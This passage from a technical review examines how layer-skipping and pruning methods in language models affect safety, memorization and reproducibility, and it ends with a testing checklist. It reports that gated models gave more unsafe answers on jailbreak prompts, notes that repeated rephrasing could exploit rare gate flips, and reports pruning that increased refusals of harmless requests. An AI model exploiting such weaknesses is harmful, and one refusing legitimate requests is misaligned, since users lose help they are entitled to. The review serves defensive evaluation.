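The comparison doesn't show how much a gate's decisions vary between inputs, because it measures how often they differ from the decision the bias alone would give. In these layers, the bias alone would give a decision to skip, so a different decision means the layer runs. The typical middle gate therefore runs its layer for 93% of inputs. A gate with a difference of 100% runs its layer for every input, so it is constant but gets the highest possible score. A gate that ran its layer for half the inputs and skipped it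 for the rest would vary the most but score only 50%.

The two results also contradict each other. A layer runs on an input only if its gate value is above 0.5, so a gate that is open for 93% of inputs must average at least 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.465. Even the layer with the lowest figure, 67%, would average at least 0.335. With an average of 0.273, the layer could run on no more than 55% of inputs. The averages may have been calculated from the biases alone, which would also explain why they varied so little between runs. They may also come from different inputs than the percentages.

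The measured speed is consistent with gates that are mostly open. If the model always skipped its nine middle layers, it could run up to 24/15 = 1.6 times as fast. It ran 1.04 times as fast on average, which corresponds to skipping about one layer per input. If the medians are typical, the model skips each middle layer on 7% of inputs and each of the other layers on 6%, or roughly one and a half layers per input. About as many of these skips would come from the layers labelled open as from those labelled skippable.

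The skips affect the output. When Sikdar forced all the gates open, perplexity rose in all ten runs, by about 1.1 on average. The LoRA matrices had been trained with some layers missing and had apparently adapted to that. Training with a fixed mask could have had the same effect, so this doesn't show that the choice of which layers to skip needs to depend on the input.

Sikdar then looked for what the gates respond to. The training texts were either requests to use software tools or problems that require planning or reasoning. A simple classifier could easily distinguish the two types using the model's states, so the information was available to the gates. But the gates' weights had almost no correlation with the direction that separates the types, and training the gates directly on these labels didn't reliably change that. The gates' decisions correlated more strongly with text length. Since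 one type was usually longer than the other, Sikdar could not separate the effect of length from that of type and concluded that the signal behind the gates remains unknown.

The gates' decisions may vary too little between inputs to explain. Sikdar tested 100 inputs per run, so a gate that opens for 93% of them closes for only seven. Many properties of the texts could match those seven cases by chance, and a real pattern could easily be missed. A larger test set, with short and long texts of both types, would provide more cases and separate the effect of length from that of type. Counting how often each gate opens on that set, and then running inputs through the layers chosen for other inputs, would show whether the gates adapt to the input.

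## How to test whether behaviour stays predictable

Pruning can remove an important behaviour and leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose a test has 980 general-knowledge questions and 20 requests that the model ought to refuse. If pruning destroys the ability to refuse and damages nothing else, the score falls by only two percentage points.

Something close to this happened to FlexiDepth, the gated version of Llama-3-8B. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested it on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and used a separate classifier to judge whether each answer was unsafe. They also used XSTest, which has harmless questions that sound dangerous. DiffSkip, a second gated model, skips only MLP computation. The static methods ShortGPT and LaCo leave 24 layers.

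| | MMLU | GSM8K | Unsafe answers (WildJailbreak) | Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | Answers stuck in a loop (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 67.0% | 70.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 0% |
| FlexiDepth | 65.5% | 65.7% | 41.7% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| DiffSkip | 63.4% | 63.3% | 31.3% | 12.0% | 91.7% |
| ShortGPT | 30.3% | 2.1% | 60.4% | 76.8% | 97.9% |
| LaCo | 33.9% | 2.6% | 41.7% | 46.4% | 88.5% |

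FlexiDepth lost 1.4 points on MMLU and gave five times as many unsafe answers. It refused more of the XSTest questions, so it did not simply become less cautious, but it refused only 5.5% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, against 21.9% for the dense model. About 95% of DiffSkip's answers on GSM8K ended in repetition, presumably after it had already given the result, and its accuracy there doesn't reflect this change.

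The table is of little use for comparing the safety of gating and static pruning, because both static models had collapsed. We can infer little about how a working pruned model would handle harmful requests from one that gets 2% on school mathematics and repeats itself until it runs out of space.

Li and Harris showed that layer skipping caused FlexiDepth's rise in unsafe answers on WildJailbreak. When they made the same model run every layer it would have skipped, the rate of unsafe answers fell to 7.6%, about the same as the dense model's. Running the skipped layers only during prefill gave a rate of 9.6%, while running them only during decode gave 36.4%. The prefill-only version also refused 27.6% of the XSTest questions, so more computation did not improve every kind of answer.

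They then trained their own gates using safety feedback. For each unsafe answer, they searched for changes in the gate decisions that made the answer safe, and trained the gates to prefer those changes. On a set of jailbreaks written by people, 25.3% of answers were unsafe, compared with 55.4% for FlexiDepth and 9.0% for the dense model. The safer gates also lowered MMLU accuracy to 58.8%, a larger drop than FlexiDepth's.

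### Heads and memorized text

Permanent pruning can also remove unwanted behavior. Language models sometimes recite passages of their training data word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, studied this in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave each of its 1,200 attention heads a learned gate whose value doesn't depend on the input, trained the gates to close as many heads as possible without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text, and switched off the 729 heads whose gates had closed.

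A passage counts as memorized if the model receives its first 32 tokens and then writes the next 32 exactly, always picking the most probable token.

| | Heads left | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 1,200 | 10.1 | 5,540 |
| Heads chosen by the gates | 471 | 9.2 | 473 |
| Heads chosen at random | 471 | 146.8 | 330 |

The pruned model could no longer recite 91% of the passages, but its perplexity was slightly better than the original's, so measuring only perplexity would have missed the loss. The random row is a useful control because a broken model also fails to recite the passages.

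Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro started from passages that the dense model could recite, so the count could only go down, and it leaves out any passage that only the pruned model recites. Exact copying is also a strict test. A model that gets each token right 93% of the time, independently, completes 32 in a row only about 10% of the time, yet a reader might still recognize most of the passage. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts or other ways of generating text could recover more, so the result doesn't guarantee privacy.

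It is also unclear what else the model lost. The heads chosen using Wikipedia text were tested only on Wikipedia text. Training the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, closed 558 heads and left 1,133 memorized passages. That version was tested only on LAMBADA. The choice of calibration text therefore changed how much memorized text survived, and it may have changed other abilities too.

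### Removing weights to increase refusals

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, changed refusals on purpose. They collected safe and unsafe answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model trained to follow instructions. For each set, they gave every weight a Wanda score that counts only activity while the model writes its answer. They then divided the unsafe score by the safe one. A weight that scores 6 on unsafe answers and 2 on safe ones gets a ratio of 3, while a weight that scores 6 on both gets a ratio of 1.

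They removed a tenth of the weights in one high-scoring part of the model, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until 3% of all weights were gone. They tried several orders of removal. The model ran no faster because the removed weights were scattered individually.

Refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. But the model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 22.7%, so part of the gain comes from refusing more often in general. A second language model rated its ordinary answers at 7.13 out of 10, down from 8.07.

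The amount removed is a poor guide to the effect. When Si and colleagues removed 3% evenly across the model in one pass, the rating of ordinary answers fell to 2.70 and 11.2% of the answers to harmful requests were still unsafe.

The original model gave 137 unsafe answers across six categories of harm. The pruned model gave 7, all of them misinformation, so a company that cared most about misinformation would find the remaining 1.2% more worrying than it sounds.

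### Where refusal is stored

Pruning can make a model refuse more or less often, so it matters which units a method removes. To find which weights affect refusal, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, compared a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it with extra safety training. They copied parts of the safety-trained model into the original and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

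| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention sublayers | 8 | 2 |
| All MLPs | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The MLPs accounted for most of the refusals, both wanted and unwanted. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLPs of four layers at a time, copying layers 8–11 had the largest effect, producing 13 refusals of harmful requests.

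This gives a reason to expect that methods that mostly skip attention, like SkipGPT, are less likely to disrupt refusals than methods that remove parts of the MLPs, like Instruction-Following Pruning. However, copying weights shows where safety training stored its changes, and the finished model may need other parts to act on them. The 100 harmful prompts also exaggerate the contrast between the safety-trained model and the original, because the first refused all of them and the second answered them.

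Other results suggest that sparing the MLPs would not be enough. Li and Harris tested Router-Tuning, a gated method, on Qwen2.5-7B, using one version that gated only attention and another that gated only MLPs. Unsafe answers on HarmBench rose from 4.4% for the dense model to 34.6% with gated attention and 42.1% with gated MLPs, although the two versions may skip different amounts of computation. Some attention heads also suppress refusal. In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that switching off about 3% of the heads, chosen for their effect on refusal, cut harmful outputs to below 10%.

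Protecting layers 8–11 would not be enough either, because FlexiDepth skips only within layers 17–32. Li and Harris found that a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests quite reliably using the state at layer 16. The model had the information it needed to refuse, but skipping a later layer could still change the answer. When a prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused if layer 21 ran and wrote the report if the gate skipped it.

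### Choosing channels while the model runs

A method that selects units for each input could in principle detect a harmful request and keep the parts needed to refuse it. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. It modifies Probe Pruning, which runs a small sample of the tokens a few layers ahead, scores channels (here, columns of the matrices that produce the output of attention and the MLP) by how active they are, and skips the lowest-scoring ones.

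The modified version also stores how active each channel usually is on harmful and on harmless prompts. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the current pattern with both. If the current pattern is closer to the harmful one, the method first keeps the channels that harmful prompts activate most, up to 30% of all channels, and then fills the remaining places by score.

For example, suppose two channels have 60% and 40% of the current activity. If the stored pattern is 70% and 30% for harmful prompts and 40% and 60% for harmless ones, the divergences are 0.02 and 0.08, so the prompt looks harmful. The published formula protects the channels when the harmful divergence minus the harmless one is above a margin. Here that difference is −0.06, and it becomes more negative the more harmful a prompt looks, so the formula taken literally would protect the channels on the wrong prompts.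 The sign is probably a misprint, since the description in words is the other way round.

With 30% of the channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The relative gain over Probe Pruning was 50% on this model but only 13% on Gemma-3-12B.

Patel and colleagues write that per-input pruning weakens safety more than static pruning does, but their experiments don't test this because they include no static method. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For the same model and pruning ratio, the rates of wrongly accepted harmful prompts for their method and Probe Pruning are 0.216 and 0.353 in the text, but 0.254 and 0.313 in the table. Their method does better in both, but the gap is 0.137 in the text and 0.059 in the table, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

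Testing at one pruning ratio is also not enough. When Llama-2-7B-chat was pruned with Probe Pruning, the toxicity of its answers peaked at a ratio of 20% and fell at higher ratios. Patel and colleagues suggest that heavier pruning may make the text flatter and less coherent, which a toxicity classifier would score as less toxic.

### Rare routes

With 64 gated sublayers, a single token could take any of 2⁶⁴ routes, about 18 billion billion, while a permanently pruned model has only one. Trained gates will use only a tiny share of these routes, and some of those only rarely.

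If one input in 10,000 takes a route on which the model misbehaves, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 10,000 tests and 0.05 for 30,000. In a service with a million requests a day, about 100 would take that route daily.

The number of possible routes is weak evidence that a gated model is less predictable, because a dense model also behaves differently on rare inputs, and the same arithmetic applies to any input that occurs once in 10,000. The more specific difference is that a gated model's output can jump when a gating decision flips.

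The SkipGPT gate from the earlier examples runs its sublayer when −0.2 times the first number in the state plus 1.5 times the second is positive. For the state (2, 0.27), the result is 0.005 and the sublayer runs. For (2, 0.26), it is −0.01 and the sublayer doesn't run. If the sublayer's update is (1, −2), the state afterwards is (3, −1.73) in the first case and (2, 0.26) in the second, so a change of 0.01 in the input changes the output by about 2.2. A dense network contains switches too, such as MLP units that compute max(0, x), but the output of such a unit shrinks to zero as it switches off.

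Most flips seem to do no harm. Li and Harris skipped one later layer while the model read harmful requests that it had refused with the layer in place. The model still refused in 170 cases and gave a harmful answer in 6. A 3% failure rate would barely change a measure of average behavior, but someone who can rephrase a request many times could look for the failures.

Testers can cover rare routes by logging the route of each test input and collecting more inputs like those that took unusual ones. They can also find gates whose two scores are nearly tied, force each of those gates the other way, and compare the answers. This takes one extra run per forced gate and directly checks for jumps in the output when a gate switches.

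It is much easier to test every mask when a method has a short list of them. IG-Pruning has 16 masks, so running 1,000 harmful prompts through each one takes 16,000 runs. Some of these runs pair a prompt with a mask the router would never choose for it, but every mask gets tested.

### Other people's requests

Even a dense model can answer the same prompt differently depending on the batch it runs in, because rounding depends on how numbers are grouped when they are added. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100 but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) explains that a different batch can make the graphics processor split a sum differently, which changes the last digits of the result. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer.

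LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between repeated runs. *CoRun* (2026) cites a study of commercially hosted models that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst test scores obtainable from repeated runs, even at settings that should always give the same answer.

In a dense model, the content of the other requests still doesn't matter. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the computation for each token as "functionally independent" of the others in the batch, with only the rounding varying. Some gated models lose this independence.

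In GateSkip, whether a token skips a sublayer can depend on the other tokens in the batch, because Laitenberger and colleagues set the threshold over the current batch. Suppose four users' tokens reach a sublayer and 75% may run. One token scores 0.697. If the others score 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, the threshold is 0.700 and the token skips. If the others score 0.685, 0.702 and 0.703, the threshold is 0.694 and it runs.

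The inference algorithm in the appendix leaves some doubt about whether this is intended. It takes a single prompt as input, but it ranks together all tokens whose text has not yet ended, which only makes sense for several texts. Anyone who uses GateSkip on a server has to choose whether to rank tokens from different prompts together, which determines whether the other prompts in a batch can affect an answer.

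Even when the model processes one prompt at a time, the threshold depends on all of the prompt's tokens, so adding a sentence at the end can change which sublayers the first sentence runs through. Probe Pruning and its modified version also score channels over a whole batch, which had 20 prompts in Patel and colleagues' experiments. One harmful request among 19 harmless ones might not shift the combined pattern enough to trigger the protection.

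The simplest remedy is a fixed threshold for each sublayer, chosen once on sample texts. In the example, a threshold of 0.695 would let the token run regardless of the other tokens processed with it. The share of computation skipped would then vary with the input instead of matching the quota. SkipGPT's gates already depend only on the token's own state.

Even with fixed thresholds, rounding can differ between batches. A score of 0.69501 in one batch may come out as 0.69499 in another, and if the threshold lies between them, the gate skips an update in one batch that it applies in the other. Kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size remove this source of variation too. LMSYS describes such kernels for SGLang, but they are slower, and *LLM-42* argues that only some work, such as safety audits and regression tests, needs exactly repeatable results.

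Recording routes helps engineers investigate a bad answer, because they can force the gates to follow the logged route without recreating the original batch. A route through 64 sublayers takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes, per token, so the log for 1,000 tokens is 8 kilobytes.

### A test list for each approach

For a permanently pruned model, the tests should come after any repair training:

1. **Repeated runs.** Run the dense and pruned models several times on the same prompts, with different random seeds and batch sizes, to learn how much the results vary when the model has not changed.
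2. **Results by category.** Report harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, written answers, memorized passages and each kind of task separately. Each category needs enough prompts. No failures in 300 prompts only makes it likely that the failure rate is below 1%.
3. **Changes prompt by prompt.** Two models that both refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests may disagree on 12 of them, six in each direction. Count both directions.
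4. **Every size in use.** Repeat the tests for each pruned version.

A gated model needs the same tests and some more:

1. **Repeated runs in different company.** Run each prompt alone and in several batches, log the routes, and count how often the route or the answer changes. Run it with a longer ending too if the threshold depends on the whole prompt.
2. **Results by route.** Group the results by mask, or by which sublayers ran if there are too many routes, and collect more inputs for the rare groups.
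3. **Forced flips.** Reverse the gates that were closest to their thresholds, especially on prompts that the model refused.
4. **Every budget the model may receive.** For L2A, this means a range of values of b. For vSkipper, it means the dense and the gated mode, and answers during which the server switches from one to the other.
5. **Routes in service.** Keep logging after release, and test the inputs whose routes never came up before.
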